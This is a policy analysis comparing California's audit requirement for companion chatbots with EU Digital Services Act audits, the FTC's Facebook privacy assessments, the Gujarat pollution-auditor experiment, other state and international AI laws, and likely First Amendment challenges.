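Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. That share is much higher than 6%, but just a few faults can make an overall opinion negative. X, formerly Twitter, received a negative overall opinion without a negative opinion on any individual obligation, because the Commission had so many open investigations into it.

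The fall from 11% to 6% is encouraging but hard to interpret. Platforms may have fixed their faults or auditors may have become more lenient, and four services were new to the second round. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the system works.

The third round of Digital Services Act audits began to appear in late November 2026. Some were still missing on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* found that child safety dominated the 2026 reports.

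### How European auditors treated child safety

Article 28(1) of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. This is about as vague as the "reasonable measures" in Adam's Law. In the second round of audits, auditors rated 52% of platforms positive on this duty, 24% positive with comments and 10% negative, and reached no conclusion on the remaining 14%. KPMG found that auditors had no consistent way of testing this duty.

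Some of the early audit tests were weak. Article 28 also forbids platforms to show users advertisements based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. EY audited both Meta and YouTube. In Meta's audit, it took "reasonable certainty" to mean the user's stated age, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 25 would have counted as an adult. In YouTube's, it wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure.

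In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their age is no longer enough (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). The guidelines are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure their child protections against them. Snapchat added the risks of access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime to its assessment. Google added risks from people turning to AI about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

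California has no equivalent guidelines, and the final amendments to Adam's Law removed the Attorney General's power to issue regulations. The European experience suggests that removing it was a mistake, because once the Commission had described good protection, companies at least had to explain how their own measures compared. However, a more complete risk assessment does not prove that children are safer.

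The Pornhub audits show that an auditor may criticise a paying client without getting it to change its policy. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

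A clean audit is not strong evidence that a service is safe. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service in the second round of audits whose opinions were all positive. In March 2026 the European Commission charged Stripchat and three other sites with letting children access pornography, according to Reuters' *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026). The charges are preliminary, so the auditor may still be right. But the problem at issue did not arise only after the audit, since the Commission had opened its investigation of Stripchat in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat*.

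### Opinions withheld and an auditor replaced

Auditors often gave no opinion on the duties that mattered most. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY left out of its conclusions on Facebook, including the duties to protect minors and to assess risks. EY explained that the Commission was investigating those subjects and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that permits these omissions, and points out that an audit is especially useful where a regulator already suspects a problem.

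The Commission later found problems in some areas that auditors had skipped. In 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Officials estimate that about 12% of under-13s in the EU use them (Irish Examiner, *Meta breaches EU law by failing to keep children off Facebook*). TikTok's first auditor, KPMG, had also declined to give an opinion on the protection of minors. In July 2026 the Commission found that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026).

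By contrast, when FTI audited X in the first round, it gave opinions on matters under investigation. It was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its opinions on matters under investigation, as advised by an industry group it belongs to. Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it expected BDO to withhold them.

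The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and Pornhub kept FTI after it gave a negative opinion. But the possibility of dismissal can influence what auditors write even if operators rarely dismiss them.

Adam's Law shares this weakness. An operator may choose a new auditor every two years without explaining why. AB 1405's independence rules restrict an auditor's ties to the operator but do not protect the auditor from losing a client over a harsh report. The European law does better because it requires published reports to name the auditor. Albert could notice the change at X because both reports were public. The Californian summaries don't have to name the auditor.

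Californian auditors could also copy the practice of withholding opinions on matters under investigation, since the Attorney General has already subpoenaed and sued OpenAI. But Adam's Law requires findings on all five parts of the report and has no exception for such matters. An auditor who left out a finding would struggle to justify it, and from 2029 AB 1405 would usually require the auditor to disclose the omission.

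### Audits of procedure

Researchers most often complain that DSA auditors checked paperwork instead of how the platforms behaved. Holznagel found some testing, but it was cautious and the reports described it only in general terms. EY, for example, confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt for a complaint about illegal content, but did not describe sending many complaints and measuring what happened to them.

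Auditors were also reluctant to interpret the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations, so it often relied on "management's definition" of a legal term. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's appeal as one made within 72 hours. EY assessed Facebook against that definition, and a company that sets its own standard is unlikely to fail unless it is careless.

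EY, KPMG and Deloitte said they gave no assurance about the design or operation of platforms' algorithms. EY said this was because algorithms may not work consistently as intended.

Solarova and colleagues examined four audits and noticed that TikTok's auditor gave an unfavourable conclusion, admitting that it could not verify whether the controls over recommendations had worked for the whole period. Other auditors faced similar difficulties and offered little evidence, but gave favourable conclusions. The sample is small, and confidential annexes may contain better evidence. Still, auditors have a reason to be less candid if candour leads to worse audit results.

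Much like California's rule on substantial modifications, the DSA requires a platform to make a new risk assessment before it adds any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Albert found at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, that recommended clearer policies for deciding when this duty applies. The auditors did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment. If California's auditors do the same, an auditor could criticise how Marlow classifies updates but not decide whether Marlow broke the law when it released its latest update.

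Audits under Adam's Law can be expected to achieve more than audits under the DSA. The DSA requires platforms to consider risks to broad matters such as public debate and fundamental rights, which auditors have no settled way to measure. Many of California's rules, such as the one-hour session limit, are specific enough for an auditor to test instead of relying on the operator's word. For the vaguer rules, auditors will probably have the same problem as in Europe.

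Adam's Law keeps the full audit reports confidential, a disadvantage that may matter more because it rules out the kind of outside review that European audits receive. Holznagel, Albert, and Solarova and colleagues all worked from published audit reports. Their criticisms give European auditors a reason to improve and the Commission a list of faults to correct.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

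The FTC, a federal consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. The resulting order, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

PwC concluded three times that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The third assessment, in 2017, did not reveal that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an outside developer's app (Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*). This became public in March 2018. The FTC then alleged that Facebook had violated its 2012 order, and in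 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

PwC's next report did find serious faults, but only after newspapers had reported the main problem. The report concluded that Facebook had not properly authorised outside developers and lacked an appropriate procedure for privacy incidents, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

In its 2013 assessment, PwC noted that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking the claims of device makers with access to Facebook's data. Facebook responded by changing the standard for the next two assessments. The 2013 assessment did identify a weakness in how Facebook supervised outside companies, but neither Facebook nor the FTC, which had received the report, made good use of it.

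Adam's Law also has a two-year cycle, an assessor chosen by the company and a focus on internal controls. It is weaker in one respect, because California's Attorney General normally gets only the operator's summary, whereas the FTC received the assessments themselves. A caveat like PwC's might therefore never reach the Attorney General. Public access was poor in both cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had to sue the FTC in 2018 for the Facebook assessments.

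Adam's Law is stronger in another respect, because its main duties are in the statute and an operator cannot avoid them by rewriting its own standards. The operator could still loosen the internal policies that show what it considers "reasonable".

The Facebook case also differs from a chatbot audit in where the harm occurred. Cambridge Analytica misused data that had already left Facebook, where PwC would have had trouble tracing it. A chatbot's replies come from the operator's own system, and the operator usually keeps a record of them, so an auditor has much better evidence available. Facebook might also have behaved worse without the assessments, and one company's history cannot show whether it would have.

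### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether companies should choose and pay their own auditors comes from a field experiment in Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants and compared them with the rest over two years.

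For the chosen plants, the researchers made these changes together:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. After the changes, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes false results as 80% more likely under the old system, which understates the difference because an 80% fall means the old rate was five times the new one.

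The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). This reduction was modest, but it is more than any of the other schemes has demonstrated. It probably happened because plants had more reason to control their emissions once they could no longer count on a flattering report.

Adam's Law includes none of these changes. It does not require any public body to repeat any of the auditor's work, and it keeps the payment arrangement that performed badly in Gujarat.

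Californian auditors may be more honest than the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who had little to fear from a false report. A large accounting firm could lose a valuable reputation and, in California, its licence. But the risk to a firm's reputation does not always prevent misconduct. Albert notes that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

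A more important difference is that pollution is easy to measure again. If an auditor reports 140 units from a chimney and a second engineer finds 300, one of them has to explain the gap. A second opinion on whether Marlow's measures are reasonable would settle much less. Re-checks would therefore work best on the factual parts of a child safety audit, such as whether a filter was on after each update or how often it failed in a repeated set of test conversations.

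Random assignment would be difficult in California, at least at first. There may be fewer than ten audited operators, and a random draw would often assign an operator an auditor that has business ties to it. Central payment would be easier, because the state could collect a fee from each operator and pay the auditor the operator chose. This might achieve little on its own, since the operator could still replace an auditor it disliked.

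The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Re-checks are still the most promising change for California because they do not require a large pool of auditors. They would also be cheap. If ten operators each had an audit every two years, the state could re-check one audit in five by examining one a year.

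## How other recent AI laws handle audits

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that require independent audits of AI companies: South Carolina in February, Illinois in July and California in September. All three leave the company to find its own auditor and, unlike the Gujarat experiment, none requires a public body to repeat any of the auditor's work. The laws differ in whom they cover, what the auditor checks and who reads the report. The Illinois law is closest to Adam's Law in wording, and South Carolina's is closest in subject.

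### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden, the law made Illinois the third state to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models and the first to require annual outside audits of those developers. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act does not cover a company that only rents such a model to run a companion app, however many children use the app.

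The audit concerns catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from weapons of mass destruction, crimes the model commits without human oversight, or loss of control over the model. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm would not come close to meeting this definition.

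From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages these risks. The auditor checks whether the developer did so, and whether it met related duties such as publishing a safety report with each new model. The weakness is that the auditor applies a standard the client wrote, as European auditors sometimes did.

Illinois's law handles newly covered companies better than Adam's Law does. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty begins. A similar provision in Adam's Law would have spared small operators the uncertainty they face in 2032.

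Much of the audit wording in Adam's Law and the Illinois act is nearly identical, including the list of security rules that a company may impose on its auditor. California's drafters probably worked from the Illinois act, which Pritzker signed six weeks before the August rewrite of Adam's Law, or from a shared source. The Illinois wording also explains the garbled clause on senior staff in Adam's Law. In Illinois, the auditor assesses the senior staff responsible for "implementation by" the developer, its employees and its contractors. California replaced "such implementation" with "those controls", so the rest of the phrase no longer makes sense. The clause almost certainly means that someone senior must make sure everybody else follows the rules.

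California copied only some of Illinois's audit requirements. An Illinois auditor must disclose the audit team's names and conflicts of interest, report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law, and describe the methods used. The version of the Adam's Law audit section that will apply requires none of this.

The biggest difference is that Illinois requires publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, a developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. The 17 August draft of Adam's Law had a similar arrangement, which California's legislators abandoned eleven days later.

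Under the version that the Illinois Senate passed, a developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. If a large audit costs $2 million, even the maximum penalty for a first violation would be cheaper than the audit.

That version also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement and requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed, whereas California has no such list. Anyone could compare the published list with the companies' websites and find a missing audit within minutes, so publicity may do more than the fines to enforce the duty.

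### New York

New York passed an audit requirement before Illinois did, but it lasted only about three months. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required large developers to have an independent auditor examine their safety and security protocols every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers also had to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's homeland security agency.

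Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the audit requirement and a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's legislators made two similar cuts to Adam's Law in August.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois.

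Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill on 15 May 2026 to bring back annual outside checks (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill would avoid several of the problems in Adam's Law. The outside verifier, not the company, would write and publish the summary. The verifier would also examine whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings.

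Under the New York bill, New York companies could use only state-accredited verifiers from 2029, and the state would have to confirm verifiers' expertise before accrediting them. California's registry opens at the same time but has no minimum qualifications. The New York bill would also let the regulator bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with AI developers for a period after they leave the verifier. California considered this restriction for AB 1405 but dropped it.

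### California's frontier law

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report the most serious safety incidents to the state. According to Cooley, the law does not require audits, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits. Its final report called "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state requires an outside audit of how a chatbot company protects teenagers, but not of how a developer prevents its model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

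Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a broader shift from self-reporting by developers to independent verification. Adam's Law fits that description, but New York moved away from independent verification in the same year, which shows that legislators are still willing to trade audits away.

### South Carolina's public audits

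The *South Carolina Social Media Regulation Act* (2026) probably covers many companion chatbots, although it does not mention them. It applies to online services used by minors and expressly includes services based "in part or in whole on artificial intelligence". Governor Henry McMaster signed it on 5 February 2026, and it took effect the same day.

A company must meet at least one of three size tests:

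- annual revenue of more than $25 million
- handling the personal data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year
- earning at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data

The company must also either know that a user is a minor or run a service directed to children. Knowledge includes any age the company has inferred for its own purposes, so a company that guesses a user is 15 when choosing advertisements cannot claim not to know the user's age.

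By 1 July each year, the company must issue a public report by an independent auditor. Goodwin's *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code Is Now in Force* (2026) lists some of the contents: the features that encourage minors to spend more time on the service, the use of their personal data, age-checking methods, and a description of the algorithms. The document must also include the number of reports the service received and an assessment of how the company handled them. The company sends a copy to the state Attorney General, who must post it online.

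South Carolina requires auditors to consult experts on minors' use of online services, according to BBB National Programs' *How South Carolina’s AADC Law Stands Apart*. BBB National Programs sells these audits, but Goodwin describes the same requirement. California lets auditors decide whether to consult such experts.

The South Carolina report is mainly descriptive and does not have to include a verdict on whether the service obeyed the law. Because the report is public, a researcher or a rival company can compare the description with the law and the product. If it were confidential, the lack of a required verdict would be a serious weakness.

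South Carolina's act requires companies to guard against harms that overlap heavily with the four covered by California's. They include severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, discrimination, and material financial or physical injury. South Carolina adds compulsive use, meaning use so persistent that it interferes with sleeping, eating or learning. An auditor examining a companion chatbot under either law would therefore look at much of the same evidence.

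The two laws treat small companies differently. California does not require an audit of Tansy, the fictional app with $40 million in revenue, until 2032. If Tansy knows it has teenage users in South Carolina, that state requires a public audit every year. Parents in California could read that report, and so could California's Attorney General, who would otherwise have no audit of Tansy.

Companies that break the South Carolina law are liable for three times the financial damages that result, with no time allowed to correct the violation first. But a missing audit rarely costs a family any money, so there would usually be no damages to triple. Officers and employees can also be personally liable for wilful and wanton violations, and the threat to individual officers is probably the stronger incentive to comply. NetChoice, a technology trade association, is challenging the law in court.

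### Chatbot laws in other states

States have passed several other laws on chatbots and minors, but none appears to require an independent audit. Tobey and colleagues also describe Adam's Law as unique in requiring one.

Colorado's 2026 law comes closest to Adam's Law on age checks. According to Eichen and Leong, it requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public. Based on draft regulations that Colorado's Attorney General released in August, they expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states. An operator could therefore build one age-check system for both, but only California would require an outside auditor to examine it.

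Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. It also restricts techniques that manipulate minors into staying in a conversation. The state enforces the law through its consumer protection act, which lets individuals sue. Washington relies on lawsuits after a child is harmed, whereas California adds an audit that might find a fault earlier.

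Legislators tend to separate frontier AI safety from child safety, as an Illinois bill shows. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. But the synopsis of the bill as introduced mentions third-party audits only for large frontier developers.

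Other states have begun to recognise AI auditors. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. It describes these states as "imposing" a framework, but the scheme in California's SB 813 is voluntary.

### Whether California was first

Newsom's office claimed that California's "annual" risk assessments for companion chatbots were the nation's first. The word "annual" is a mistake, and whether the rest of the claim is true depends on how much importance one gives to the words "companion chatbots".

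California and Maryland had already required companies to assess risks to children online. Goodwin notes that both states' age-appropriate design codes used data protection impact assessments, in which a company examines how its service handles children's information. Those assessments applied to online services generally but had a narrower purpose. California may well be the first state to require a broad assessment of harms to children specifically for companion chatbots, so the governor's claim is defensible on this point.

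A similar claim about audits needs more qualification:

| Claim | Is it right? |
|---|---|
| First state to require an independent audit of AI companies | No. South Carolina's law covers AI services, and Illinois also acted before California |
| First state to require independent audits concerned with children's safety online | No. South Carolina did so seven months earlier |
| First state to require child safety audits in a law written for companion chatbots | Yes, on the evidence of Tobey and colleagues |

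South Carolina will also have the longer record, because its annual deadline had already passed once when Newsom signed Adam's Law.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla called Adam's Law the most comprehensive set of protections in the United States for children who interact with chatbots. The law's 14 barred behaviours, time limits and audits support that description, although South Carolina gives the public more information.

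### The European Union's AI Act

One of two checks in the EU's AI Act that people might compare with a Californian audit is the conformity assessment, which establishes that a "high-risk" AI system meets the act's requirements before it goes on sale. For most uses on the high-risk list, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval.

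Negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The delay makes little difference to children who use companion chatbots, because ordinary companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list. Their providers mainly have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

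The act also regulates general-purpose models, including those behind many chatbots. Its duties for their developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one, so it covers more models.

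A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators assess such a model, unless it is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could be important while there are few qualified evaluators. Adam's Law has no such exception, so a company that skipped an audit because it could not find an auditor would be breaking the law.

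External evaluators under the code test the model itself, so they might produce the independent test results that a Californian audit can lack. But the code requires developers to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is very relevant to a lonely teenager, and the code focuses on manipulation on a large scale.

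### The United Kingdom's children's risk assessments

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has the nearest equivalent to California's risk assessment. Social platforms and search services that children are likely to use had to complete a children's risk assessment by 24 July 2025. They must repeat it before any significant change to the service's design or operation. California has a similar rule for substantial modifications.

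The British rule is stricter. Unlike California's, it applied to services already on the market, and it requires companies to consider children in different age groups separately. The regulator, Ofcom, also expects companies to review their assessments at least once a year, even if the product hasn't changed.

British companies do not have to pay for regular independent audits, but the regulator, Ofcom, can order an expert's report on a company it has doubts about. Ofcom appoints the expert or approves the company's choice, and the company pays. This makes the expert less dependent on the company's goodwill. However, Ofcom has to suspect a problem first, while a regular audit can find one that nobody has noticed.

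Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It does not have to determine how many children a missing assessment affected, which is the hardest question about penalties under Adam's Law.

The British act does not cover every companion chatbot. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the act applies to sites where users share chatbots they have created, and to AI tools that search several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user may not be covered. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes chatbots that only talk privately with one user.

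### Federal commitments and bills

No federal law requires an audit of a companion chatbot. At the end of September 2026, leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach that, according to WilmerHale, favours self-regulation over government oversight. The resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments.

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that missed the December deadline would break the agreement without violating any law.

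Only some of the companies on the list will need Californian audits, and some companies that need audits are not on it. OpenAI, Google and Meta are in both groups. Snap must have its chatbot audited in California but has not joined this commitment. Anthropic has joined, but it needs no child safety audit because it bars users under 18.

The main federal bill with child safety audits is the Kids Online Safety Act, which Goodwin described in July as still pending before Congress. The Senate version introduced in 2025 would require platforms to publish an annual report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit. The requirement would cover only platforms that have more than 10 million monthly users in the United States and mainly host a community forum for user-generated content. Instagram would need an audit, but a chatbot that talks with each child in private probably would not, so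 the bill would not close the largest gap in federal law.

### The laws compared

The table includes laws that require only a company's own assessment, because these are the ones most often confused with audits.

| Law | Who is covered | What is checked | How often | Who may check | Who sees the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, California | Companion chatbots open to children; revenue of $500 million or more until 2032 | Internal controls for child safety | Every two years, and before riskier updates | Independent auditor, registered from 2029 | Company; Attorney General gets a summary, or the report for cause; public gets a vaguer summary | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional |
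| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with catastrophic risk rules | Every year from 2028 | Competent auditor with no financial ties | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Carolina | Online services used by minors, above a low size threshold | Design, data use and practices affecting minors | Every year | Independent auditor who consults experts on minors | Public | Three times financial damages; personal liability if wilful |
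| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | No audit; published framework | Framework reviewed yearly | Company itself | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | No audit; published framework | Framework reviewed yearly | Company itself | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | The model's systemic risks | Before release, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | European Commission; public may get a summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
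| UK Online Safety Act | Social and search services children are likely to use | Risks to children | Before significant changes; yearly review expected | Company itself; Ofcom can order an expert report | Ofcom; large services publish a summary | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million |
| Local Law 144, New York City | Employers using automated hiring tools | Bias by race and gender | Every year | Auditor with no part in the tool | Public gets a summary | $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |
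| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users | Compliance with the act, including child protection | Every year | Independent firm with no recent related work for the platform | Public, with redactions | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Adam's Law has the longest interval between regular audits and requires the least public disclosure of the results. But it is the only law in the table that requires an audit before a company releases an update that its own assessment found to be riskier for children.

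### Whether one audit could satisfy several laws

An audit done for another law is unlikely to satisfy Adam's Law too, because California requires the audit's scope to be substantially similar to its own. South Carolina's audit is the closest match among the American laws, but an auditor there could fully describe a chatbot's design without establishing whether its operator followed a crisis protocol.

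The frontier laws are much more consistent with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois, New York and California laws "substantially harmonized" and predicts that they will work as a national standard. A developer can use nearly the same framework in all three states, so an Illinois auditor who finds that the company ignored it will also have evidence of violations in New York and California. Those two states chose not to require audits but may benefit from the ones Illinois requires.

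A company could commission one child safety investigation and have the auditor write several reports from it, because the same interviews, release records and test results would be useful in California, South Carolina and Europe. The company would have to follow the strictest law on each point. It would need an investigation every year for South Carolina and the EU, the team would have to consult experts on minors, and from 2029 the auditor would have to be registered in California. For a European audit, the auditor also must not have done related consulting for the company in the previous year.

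South Carolina requires a public report, which a company can also reuse in states that allow confidential ones. Operators that combine their audits may therefore end up publishing much of what Adam's Law lets them withhold.

From the start of 2028 to the end of 2030, OpenAI will probably have to undergo three audits each in Illinois, South Carolina and the EU, and two in California, for a total of 11. It could combine them into three rounds of work.

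A federal scheme might reduce the number of audits further. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules if the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict. The White House Accord would not qualify in its present form because it is voluntary and requires nothing. If the standards due in January led to a guidance document that made audits compulsory for the companies that adopted it, Illinois officials would find it harder to decide whether that document qualified. Adam's Law has no equivalent provision, so a federal audit would count in California only if it examined much the same child safety controls.

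Companies would save money by combining audits, but regulators would lose the benefit of a second opinion. If a single firm examined a chatbot for South Carolina, California and the EU and missed a faulty filter, all three reports would repeat the mistake, whereas one of several separate firms might notice it.

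## Whether courts or Congress could block the requirements

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block Adam's Law or announced a plan to do so. But technology companies are already fighting other Californian laws on children. Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November over the state's ban on addictive social media features for users under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, is challenging a separate law that requires mental health warnings on social media. It argues that the state cannot make platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

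Opponents could bring a similar challenge to Adam's Law before most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. NetChoice is the obvious candidate because its members Google and Meta will both need audits. OpenAI would be an awkward plaintiff because it publicly supported the bill.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts apply one of three tests to a compulsory disclosure:

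- Strict scrutiny: the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Few laws survive this.
- Intermediate scrutiny: the state needs a substantial interest that the rule directly advances. This is the usual test for commercial speech.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case: the state may require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

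Much of the argument is therefore about which test applies. Lawfare explains that the Supreme Court narrowed the lenient *Zauderer* test by refusing to apply it to disclosures about abortion. Companies can now argue that a stricter test should apply even to a factual disclosure if its subject is controversial.

### The two rulings of 2024

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online businesses to write a report on the risks their services posed to children, including exposure to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. The Attorney General could get a report on request (*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024).

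NetChoice sued, and in August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that the state probably could not make businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful material. The court reasoned mainly that writing the required report was compelled speech, because a business had to give its opinion on a contested subject, and that the duty to reduce the risks made companies act as censors for the state. In a passage that AEI quotes, the judges objected to "delegating the controversial question" of what content may harm children to the companies themselves.

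The same three judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* a few weeks later. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on the posts they flagged in those categories, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The trial judge had applied the lenient test, but the appeals court treated the reports as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It also suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service.

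### What has happened since

California settled the X case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement to report on categories of content. The Design Code case continued over the law's other provisions, and the requirement to produce risk reports remains blocked.

In March 2026 NetChoice lost much of what it had won against the rest of the Design Code, when the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lifted the injunction against the act as a whole and against its age estimation rule. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in general instead of its effect on one company, but it had not shown the court the law's full range of applications. The judges kept the rules on data use and dark patterns blocked because they found those rules too vague. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) describes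 the court's recent decisions as encouraging for child safety laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the state.

AB 226, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, will soon replace the Design Code with what WilmerHale calls a similar but stricter framework. The 2024 ruling still binds trial courts in California.

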